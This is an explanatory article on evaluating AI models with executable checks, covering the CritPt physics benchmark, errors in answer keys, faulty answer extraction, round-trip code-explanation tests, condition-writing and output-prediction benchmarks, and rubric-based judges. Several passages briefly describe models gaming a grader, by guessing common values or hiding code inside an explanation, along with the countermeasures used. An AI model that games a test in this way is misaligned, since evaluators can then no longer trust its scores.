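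Guessing is a particular problem in physics because values such as 0, 1/2 and π turn up often. Some quantities are also the same for materials with very different internal structures, so a model could get them right without understanding the material in the question. The physicists therefore ask for answers that are hard to guess, such as a decimal with many digits, a large whole number or a long formula. The full answer to the quantum challenge, for example, contains a fraction with powers of p up to the fifth. If a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, they ask several related ones and give credit only if the model gets them all right. With five independent questions, this cuts the chance of passing by guessing at random from 50% to about 3%.

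The answers to the other 70 challenges are private. Developers can submit answers to a grading server at most ten times a day, and each submission must answer all 70. The server returns only the overall score, which makes it hard to find individual answers by trial and error.

### SciCode, TPBench and FrontierMath

Zhu and colleagues took parts of this design from three earlier benchmarks. SciCode and TPBench both use functions with test cases, and FrontierMath has answers that are hard to guess.

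| Benchmark | What the model submits | How the harness checks it |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt | A number, formula or function in a template | Tolerances, SymPy or test cases |
| SciCode | Functions for the steps of a scientific computation | Test cases for each function |
| TPBench | A function that evaluates the result of a theoretical-physics problem | Test cases |
| FrontierMath | Code that returns one definite object, such as a large whole number | Comparison with a stored answer |

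SciCode is the closest to ordinary programming. It has 288 test questions taken from 80 laboratory problems in 16 scientific fields, according to *CritPt Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A model might have to write one function that sets up a physical system and another that simulates it. In TPBench, the model has to do the physics first, then write a function mainly to submit the resulting formula.

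FrontierMath uses code more like the program that printed the pendulum's period. The model can run any amount of computation, but the harness checks only one final object, so there is no second input that might expose a wrong method. The benchmark relies on answers that are too unusual to guess. This suits much of mathematics, where a question often has one particular answer and no inputs to vary.

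A more recent approach grades a piece of scientific work instead of an answer to a question. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes Terminal-Bench-Science, in which an agent carries out research tasks from a command line and must pass every test for a task. The 70 tasks come from the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

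When CritPt came out in 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy of any model without tools, at 5.7%, and no other model got above 2%. Without tools, GPT-5 solved only 3 of the 70 challenges in at least four out of five attempts. Its average accuracy rose to 10.6% with a code interpreter, which let it run programs as it worked, and to 12.6% with web search as well.

The best score on the original challenges is now 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. Many of the failures seem to come from faults in the benchmark, so the best models can probably solve more entry-level research problems in physics than this score suggests.

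*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks, including CritPt. Physics faculty and graduate researchers reviewed the questions, the reference solutions and the models' answers. Most of the answers they checked that had been marked wrong involved an incorrect reference solution, an ambiguous question or a grading error. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports 12 genuine physics errors out of 250.

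The experts then corrected the reference solutions and repaired or dropped the flawed questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. On the 54 CritPt challenges that the experts kept, it solved 94.4% at least once in four attempts. Sous's essay on the audit, *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), gives the model's score on the original CritPt as 32%. The two CritPt figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one leaves out the discarded challenges and counts a success on any of four attempts. Still, the change of measure seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

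A second version of CritPt has since corrected errors, typing mistakes and vague statements. When Artificial Analysis started using it, seven leading models each solved the same 30 of the 70 challenges on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis made a harder set from the other 40. Each of those seven models must therefore have scored at least 43% on the full second version, which is higher than the best score on the original. Some of this improvement may come from tools, because models can run code on the second version, whereas Artificial Analysis tests them on the original without an agent harness.

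Mathematics has had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. People who can write a very hard question can still answer it wrongly, and few others can check their work.

The models can now do some of that checking. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) presents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the finished set, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). When the researchers showed Astra the reference answers, it still rejected some of them as wrong, and several of the physicists then found small mistakes in their own calculations, according to the Chinese news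 site 虎嗅网 in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). The published score is 98% (49 out of 50), at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

Corrections of this kind tend to push scores up. Reviewers naturally look at the answers the harness rejected, so they find the cases where the model was right and the reference wrong. They are less likely to notice when a model and a reference share a mistake. With answers as unusual as CritPt's, two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong result by chance, but they could both make the same tempting approximation. Anyone correcting an answer key should therefore also check a sample of the accepted answers.

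### When the harness reads the wrong number

A model can also fail because the harness picks the wrong part of its reply. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) describes a case in which a data-analysis system called LAMBDA had to calculate the probability that a loan in a set of records belonged to someone who owned a home or had a mortgage. Its program printed the correct answer, 0.61, but also the first five rows of a table with 55 columns, which filled the reply with numbers. The code contained `round(probability, 2)`, which rounds to two decimal places. The harness took the 2 as LAMBDA's answer and marked it wrong.

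On another run with the same question, LAMBDA again computed 0.61. This time the harness found it because the reply had a different layout, and the verdict changed.

Zheng and Hsu ran LAMBDA on 153 questions with numerical answers. A person read the full record for each one and found 72 correct answers. They then compared three ways of finding the answer automatically:

| Method | Correct answers found | Score for LAMBDA |
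|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 19 of 72 | 12% |
| Look for numbers near words from the question | 62 of 72 | 41% |
| Have a language model read replies that fail the word search | 70 of 72 | 46% |
| Human reader | 72 of 72 | 47% |

None of the automatic methods accepted a wrong answer, so all their errors made LAMBDA look worse. The simplest method marked only about one in eight of its answers correct, when nearly half were. The human labels came from one person, who had seen some of the automatic grades, but once that person had found the number, it was usually easy to tell whether it matched the reference.

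Asking LAMBDA for the answer again also raised the share of questions with a gradable answer, from 36% to 97%. LAMBDA usually ends its replies with suggestions for what to do next, often in a numbered list. When the harness couldn't identify an answer, it sent a short follow-up asking for only the number. Repeating the original question in the follow-up made almost no difference, so LAMBDA had apparently not lost track of what it was calculating.

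Submitting the answer as a function with a fixed name, as in CritPt's template, mostly avoids this problem, because the harness can call the function and ignore the rest. But a model can still score zero for reasons unrelated to physics. In its runs of the second version, Artificial Analysis gives no credit if the model runs out of turns before submitting, if it uses up its text allowance on reasoning, or if the provider's safety filter blocks the question. Results would be easier to interpret if evaluators reported these cases separately from wrong answers.

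A template can't help when the question allows more than one reasonable method. On another question, LAMBDA gave a p-value of 0.006, but the reference answer was 0.012. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. LAMBDA had counted extreme results in only one direction, while the reference counted both, which doubles the p-value. A tolerance wide enough to accept 0.006 would also accept many wrong answers. If only one method is acceptable, whoever writes the question has to specify it.

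### Is it testing physics or programming?

To pass a function-based physics question, a model has to get the physics right and write working code, so a failure could come from an error in either. In the pendulum question, a model that uses the right formula but gives Python's trigonometric functions degrees instead of radians would fail every test that involves an angle.

The mixture is more complicated when models can run code while solving the problem. CritPt's quantum challenge is an example. Its circuit has five two-qubit operations, each followed by either no error or one of 15 kinds of error. That makes 16^5, or about a million, combinations. A program can go through all of them, while a model working only in text has to find a shortcut. GPT-5 solved the challenge in none of five attempts without tools, four of five when it could run code, and two of five when it could also search the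 web. Five attempts are too few to show that searching did any harm.

Whether this is a fair test of physics depends on what the score is for. Physicists use computers, so someone choosing a research assistant should let the model use one too. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model can find the shortcut can't tell from an answer it found by exhaustive computer search.

Evaluators can partly separate knowledge of a subject from programming ability. Most CritPt answers are numbers or formulas, which take very little code, and its template already contains the necessary imports. For longer functions, an evaluator could give the model the correct formula and ask only for the code, so that any remaining failure is a programming failure. Artificial Analysis did something similar when it ran SciCode, by including background notes from scientists in the prompt. That makes SciCode more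 a test of turning science into working code than of knowing the science.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Testing a function on many inputs catches more faulty reasoning than checking a single number does, but it still tests only the result. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the first n odd numbers. A model could work out the first few sums, see 1, 4, 9 and 16, and submit this:

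```python
def odd_sum(n):
    return n ** 2
```

The function is correct for every positive whole number, so no test will reject it, but the model may have only found a pattern. Such patterns can be misleading. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Checking only the first 40 cases would give as much reason to trust this pattern as the one for odd numbers.

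Two mistakes can also cancel out. If a model wrongly doubles a quantity in one line of a derivation and wrongly halves it in a later one, it still gets the right formula, and its function passes on every input. This may not matter much to somebody who only wants to use the formula, but it matters more to a student who copies the derivation or a physicist who adapts it to a slightly different problem where only one of the mistakes applies.

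Zhu and colleagues try to choose quantities that change if the reasoning is wrong, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Checkpoints, the simpler steps leading up to a full challenge, also help, since a model that solves the challenge but fails these steps probably deserves a closer look. In the second version of CritPt, models submit their derivation along with their answer, so a physicist can at least read it afterwards.

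A mathematics task can instead ask for a formal proof when the reasoning matters most. To get credit for the odd numbers, the model would have to prove that the pattern continues for every n. This is rarely possible in physics, because many derivations depend on judging which effects are small enough to ignore, and a proof checker can only confirm what follows from that choice.

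## Can execution test an explanation or a high-level answer?

Running code can check some of the claims in an explanation, but it usually can't show whether the stated reasons are right or whether they help the person who asked. CritPt works for physics because each of its questions has a definite number, formula or function as its answer. Questions like "Why does this program fail?", "Which of these designs is better?" and "How does this project handle logins?" mostly don't have answers of that kind.

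A good answer to the login question might be three paragraphs that name files and functions, with no code for the harness to run. Two good answers may also differ, since one could follow a password from the web page to the database while another could focus on how the project remembers who has logged in. The better design depends on how many people will use the program and who will maintain it. The person asking also wants to understand something, and an entirely true answer can still be useless to a beginner.

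Programmers often ask such questions. For *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) extracted 127,415 questions about understanding code from the GitHub issues of 12 projects and sorted them, mostly with GPT-5. About 35% asked how something works, and 23% asked why.

### A correct fix with a false explanation

This function is supposed to put an item in a shopping basket, starting a new basket if the caller doesn't supply one:

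```python
def add_item(item, basket=[]):
    basket.append(item)
    return basket
```

The call `add_item("tea")` returns `["tea"]`, as it should. But if `add_item("milk")` comes next, it returns `["tea", "milk"]`. Suppose a programmer asks why, and a model replies with this new version:

```python
def add_item(item, basket=None):
    if basket is None:
        basket = []
    basket.append(item)
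    return basket
```

The model adds that Python keeps a function's local variables after the function finishes, so the old basket was still there on the next call. The new code passes both of these tests:

```python
assert add_item("tea") == ["tea"]
assert add_item("milk") == ["milk"]
```

The explanation is false, because Python discards those variables when a call ends. The bug occurs because Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, and reuses that list whenever the caller leaves out the basket. A programmer who believes the model's explanation has a working function but won't recognise the same mistake in `def log(message, time=datetime.now())`, which gives every message the time when Python defined the function.

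Because a correct output can hide a mistake like this, *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) introduces a benchmark that grades the reasoning itself. An explanation that covers all the code can still be wrong. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) cites an early study of line-by-line explanations written by a model, in which 90% of them covered every part of the code but only 67.2% were correct.

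### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

One way to test an explanation of a program is to see whether a model can rebuild the program from it. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this in its HumanEvalExplain benchmark. A model gets a working HumanEval function without its docstring and writes an explanation. The same model then writes the function from the explanation alone, and the harness runs the result against the usual tests.

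A model could cheat by hiding the code in its explanation. The researchers therefore delete any stretch of 20 or more characters that the explanation shares with the function. They also limit the explanation to the length of the original docstring.

GPT-4 rebuilt 64.6% of the Python functions from its own explanations, compared with 86.6% when it worked from the original docstrings. In C++, the figures were 38.4% and 78.7%. Some of the loss had little to do with understanding. Models were bad at judging length, so they often wrote too little or exceeded the limit, which cut off the end of the explanation. StarCoder, an open model, scored zero because it wrote code instead of an explanation.

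Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, extended the method to real software. A model describes a few lines from a project in at most 128 characters. The harness replaces those lines with a comment containing the description, the same model writes the missing code, and the harness runs the project's own tests on the result. Nobody has to write new questions or tests. The researchers used 5,961 passages from 58 Python projects.

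They first discarded every passage whose deletion changed no test result. This removed about 40% of the sampled passages, even though the tests executed all of them. Without this step, a model could have been credited with rebuilding such a passage when it had written nothing.

One example comes from a function that skips items it has seen recently. The passage removes the oldest item from the function's memory once the memory is full. Gemini Pro described the passage three times. One description listed the operations but omitted the condition that the memory must be full, and another was wrong. The third gave the purpose and the condition, and only the code rebuilt from that one passed. A careful reader would have ranked the descriptions the same way.

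### What the rebuilder adds

The rebuilder may not need the description at all. A function called `is_palindrome` already gives away its task. Allamanis and colleagues check for this by repeating the rebuild with the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of the description. They call the difference between the two success rates the lift. These are some of their results on HumanEval:

| Model | Rebuilt from its own description | Rebuilt without one | Lift |
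|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 points |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 points |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 points |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 points |

Gemini Nano 2 did nearly as well without its descriptions as with them, so its 18.9% score is very weak evidence of how well it explains code. Gemini Pro did equally well without a description, but descriptions helped it much more than they helped Nano 2.

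The lift still doesn't show why the descriptions helped Pro more. Pro may write better descriptions or follow them better. Allamanis and colleagues deliberately used the same model for both steps, because poor descriptions from one model would make a different rebuilder look bad at programming. That makes sense for an overall measure of a model. Anyone grading explanations should instead give every model's explanations to the same rebuilder.

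Across seven models, the rebuild score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary HumanEval score. Allamanis and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is valid, and it does support using the score to measure coding ability. But a score that follows coding ability so closely may contain little separate information about how well a model explains.

A strong rebuilder can also repair a bad description, and you can't tell from the lift that this has happened. Told that a function "finds the average by adding the numbers and dividing by the largest", a good model might correct the error and write a normal average. The description would then get credit because it contains the word "average". One check is to give the rebuilder deliberately wrong descriptions and count how often its code still passes.

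The false explanation of the basket bug would be even harder to catch. Suppose a model describes the repaired function as "adds an item to the basket, making a new list if the caller gave none, because Python keeps local variables between calls". The words before "because" are enough to rebuild the function. The reason that follows is wrong but doesn't affect the code, so no test of the rebuilt function can detect it.

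### When the explainer is a student

Programming teachers use the same method to mark "explain in plain English" questions, which ask students to say what a piece of code does. Here is an invented example:

```python
def f(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        t = t + x
    return t / len(xs)
```

One student writes that the function returns the average of the numbers. Another writes that it sets t to 0, adds each x in xs to t, and returns t divided by the length of xs. A model can turn either answer into working code. But the teacher set the question to find out whether students can see what the code is for, and the second answer doesn't show that.

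Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, had GPT-4 write code from students' answers to past exam questions in an introductory Python course, then ran the code against tests. The test results agreed moderately with human graders' marks. The main disagreement was over line-by-line answers, which the human graders marked more strictly.

The paraphrase can even score higher than the better answer. The function above raises an exception when the list is empty. A rebuilder that follows the second student's steps will reproduce this, but one told only to return an average might sensibly return 0, and would then fail if the suite includes a test that expects the exception.

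*Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) compared several automatic graders on 3,064 student answers and found that most were 86% to 88% accurate. The code-generation grader was slightly more lenient than the others, but students liked it best. According to *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025), students may also be able to answer in their own language, because the grader only needs a description that a model can turn into code. That study also tries to classify the level of understanding an answer shows, which a pass or fail result can't indicate.

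Rebuilding the code from an explanation is a good way to find missing steps and wrong details in the explanation. A person or a model judge still has to decide whether it conveys the code's purpose. Limiting the explanation's length helps only when the code is too long to paraphrase within the limit.

### Stating an answer as conditions

A model can also put its understanding into a form that runs directly. For the averaging function, it could write one function that says which inputs are allowed (a precondition) and another that says what must be true of the result (a postcondition):

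```python
def precondition(xs):
    assert len(xs) > 0

def postcondition(xs, result):
    assert min(xs) <= result <= max(xs)
```

For lists of whole numbers, this postcondition accepts every correct average, but it also accepts the median or the first number in the list. Replacing its last line with `assert math.isclose(result * len(xs), sum(xs))` makes it much stricter. The harness can measure the difference by running both postconditions on outputs already known to be right or wrong.

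Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models this way in *CodeSpecBench*. In the simpler half of the benchmark, a model reads one of 2,494 problems from the programming site LeetCode and writes the two conditions without seeing a solution. LeetCode's judging system determined which test inputs were valid and supplied the right outputs. The researchers collected wrong outputs, about 68 per problem, from three models' attempts at the problems. The conditions pass only if they accept all the valid examples and reject all the invalid ones.

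The harder half uses the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model gets the issue and the relevant code, and writes preconditions and postconditions for the functions that the developers' fix changes. The harness checks the preconditions before each call to those functions and the postconditions after it. The conditions must hold for every call when the tests run on the repaired project, and must raise an error when the new tests run on the unrepaired one.

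| Model and task | Accepted all valid behaviour | Rejected all invalid behaviour | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, single functions | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single functions | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single functions | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, real projects | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, real projects | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
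| GPT-5-mini, real projects | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |

The conditions for single functions were mostly too loose, like the first postcondition above, while those for real projects more often rejected correct behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote adequate conditions for about a fifth of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, although Anthropic reports that it solves 77.2% of them. Chen, Dai and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at writing code without deeply understanding what the code is supposed to do. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because Anthropic's figure comes from an agent that could explore the project and run code, while the models in this experiment worked from the code they were given. Many of these models' failures on real projects came from mishandling other parts of the project that the conditions depended on.

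The LeetCode results are a fairer comparison and still show a large gap. Qwen3-32B solved 71.2% of the problems but wrote adequate conditions for fewer than 18%. However, about half of the failures the researchers analysed, which came from two other models, concerned the type or range of the inputs. A model that doesn't rule out text where the problem expects a number may understand the problem and just not have been thorough, and Python programmers often leave out such checks.

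Conditions can also express part of an answer to "why does this fail?". *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) has a model describe a bug with executable conditions and property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs. For the basket bug, the rule could be that two calls without a basket must never share a list. A harness can run that test and detect the failure. The first version of such a test is often wrong, and with DeepSeek V3.2, automatic refinement improved correctness by 50.2%. A failing test shows that the problem is real and when it occurs, but not necessarily that the model has found the cause.

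### Predicting what a program will do

Harnesses can also run the program in the question rather than a program in the answer. *CRUXEval* (2024) gives a model a short Python function and has it either predict the output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. Checking either answer takes almost no work, because the harness only has to run the function.

The benchmark has 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. In 2024 the best open models predicted 44% of the outputs correctly. By February 2026, Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on records of running programs, reached 85.0%, according to *Debugging code world models* (2026). Text outputs accounted for 73% of its wrong predictions, although they made up only 46% of all outputs. In some of these cases, the model may have interpreted the function correctly but made a small slip, such as misplacing one character.

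Models are worse at predicting the output of longer and more complicated code. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), average accuracy fell from 72.29% on the simplest problems to 36.13% on the most complex. Models can also contradict themselves. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026), they had to work out a program's output and then recover the original input from it, and they often lost information or invented details.

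These tests don't work if the model can run code. *Codoku* (2026) reports that an agent using GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes. So the evaluator has to switch off the model's tools, which makes the test less like ordinary programming.

It is also unclear how well a good score predicts other abilities. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment from the development of Code World Model. Adding records of running Python programs to a small model's training raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. This suggests that following a program step by step and repairing a project are fairly separate skills, though the experiment used one small model and larger ones may benefit more.

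A model can predict a program's output without identifying the program's purpose. Given the averaging function and the input `[2, 4, 6]`, it can add the numbers to get 12 and divide by 3 without identifying the result as an average.

Prediction is more useful for testing a reason, provided someone picks a case where the true reason and the false one lead to different results. Take the original basket function and supply a new list on the first call:

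```python
add_item("tea", [])
add_item("milk")
```

If Python kept local variables between calls, the second call would return `["tea", "milk"]`. It returns `["milk"]` because the first call did not use the default list. A model that predicts the result from its explanation should get this wrong, and a correct prediction contradicts the explanation. The drawback is that each explanation needs its own suitable test case. A model could suggest some, but a person should check that they distinguish the two reasons.

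### Marking prose against a rubric

A person or a model has to read the answer to grade most of what execution cannot test. Benchmarks usually use a model judge with a rubric and a reference answer, then compare some of its scores with human scores.

SWE-QA, the benchmark that Peng and colleagues built from their survey of questions, has 720 questions about 15 Python projects, divided equally among what, why, where and how questions. A model with access to the code drafted the reference answers, and experienced developers corrected them. The references average 267 words, and the corrections changed about 42 of those, so candidates that write like the drafting model may have an advantage.

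Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each answer five times, giving up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence. The best system, GPT-5.1 with an agent that could search the project, scored 70.8 out of 100. Without any access to the project, GPT-5.1 scored 61.4, which seems high.

More than half of those 61.4 points came from relevance and clarity. The answers averaged only 9.6 out of 20 for correctness and 7.4 for completeness. When the criteria are added together, clarity and relevance can offset errors in an answer. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) also adds up its criteria, grading explanations of failing programs on six yes-or-no questions. Only two of the six concern whether the explanation identifies the problem and gives a coherent chain of causes. The others cover readability, brevity, useful next steps and a basis in the supplied material,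 so an explanation with the wrong cause could still score four out of six. A better rule would give no credit for style unless the main claim is right, much as FrontierCode gives zero to a change that fails a blocker.

Peng and colleagues also asked three software engineers to mark the answers from five systems, all based on GPT-5.1. The engineers ranked the systems in the same order as the judge but gave higher marks, by 5 points for the weakest system and about 12 for the two strongest. The researchers call this high agreement. The matching order supports using the judge to rank systems, but the results are averages and don't show how often the judge and the engineers agreed about a particular answer. Both were also given the reference answer, so a mistake in it could have misled both.

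Some of the questions don't need a judge. A program can compare the answer to "Where does the project define this name?" with a stored file and line, and it can list all the subclasses of a class. InfiBench, which Peng and colleagues list as having 234 questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, uses a mixture of checks, which makes sense for free-form questions. If an answer includes code, tests can run it. If a correct answer has to mention a particular setting, a program can search for the setting's name, although a simple search would also accept "never use this setting".

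### Answers that are supposed to teach

Answers to students' questions are also hard to score by execution, because the best answer may deliberately withhold the working code. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, collected 170 real questions from a Python course. One student asked why a program that calculated the distance between two places gave a slightly wrong result. The program converted the angles to radians with lines such as `math.radians(x1)` but never stored the converted values.

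A model could fix the student's whole program, and the fixed program would pass every test, but the student might make the same mistake again. The expert's reference answer instead explains that the converted value is lost unless the program assigns it to a variable, gives a one-line example, and leaves the student to correct the rest.

Van Mullem and colleagues had a model judge score answers from 0 to 5 by how many of the expert's teaching points they covered. On 100 answers that an expert had also scored, the judge gave the same mark as the expert 55% of the time and came within one point 91.66% of the time. After allowing for chance, agreement was 0.655 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers appear to have adjusted the judge's instructions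 using the same 100 answers.

Being within one point is also a loose standard on a six-point scale when the averages being compared differ by only 0.4. The answers the course's teachers had given averaged 2.9, and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 3.3. The judge's errors on individual answers may largely cancel over 170 questions, but any consistent preference for fuller answers would not. Such a preference could count against the teachers, who wrote under time pressure and could attach a short comment to the relevant line of code, which may have been all the student needed.

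Model judges have become better at telling whether code is correct, but that doesn't mean they mark prose well. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reviewed automatic marking of short written answers in general and found it still difficult, even though models have improved quickly on other tasks.

Testing the student is a stronger check on a teaching explanation than any reader's opinion. If students given one kind of explanation later find a similar bug on their own more often than students given another, the first kind probably helped more. Such a trial needs many students and takes weeks, so it can't replace routine marking, but it could show whether the explanations a judge marks highly help students learn.

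The table shows the strongest practical check for each kind of question. Several of them combine running code with reading.

| Question | Strongest check available | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that does this | Thorough hidden tests, or a formal proof if there is a good specification | Requirements that nobody tested or specified |
| What does this program return for this input? | Run the program and compare, with the model's own tools switched off | Whether the model knows what the program is for |
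| What must be true of the inputs and the result? | Run the model's conditions on known right and wrong behaviour | Mistakes that the examples don't include |
| What does this function do? | Rebuild it with a fixed model, compare with a rebuild without the explanation, and have a reader check the purpose | False reasons that don't affect the code |
| Where in the project is this? | Compare with a stored file and line | Other correct locations that the key leaves out |
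| Why does this program fail? | Reproduce the failure, then run a case where the stated cause and its rivals predict different results | Causes that nobody thought of |
| How does this project handle logins? | An expert reader with access to the code, who runs the claims that can be run | Mistakes that the expert shares |
| Which design is better? | Agree on the criteria first, measure those that a program can measure, and have experienced maintainers judge the rest | Needs that appear only later |
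| Can you help me understand this? | Give the student a similar problem afterwards | Benefits or harm that appear later |
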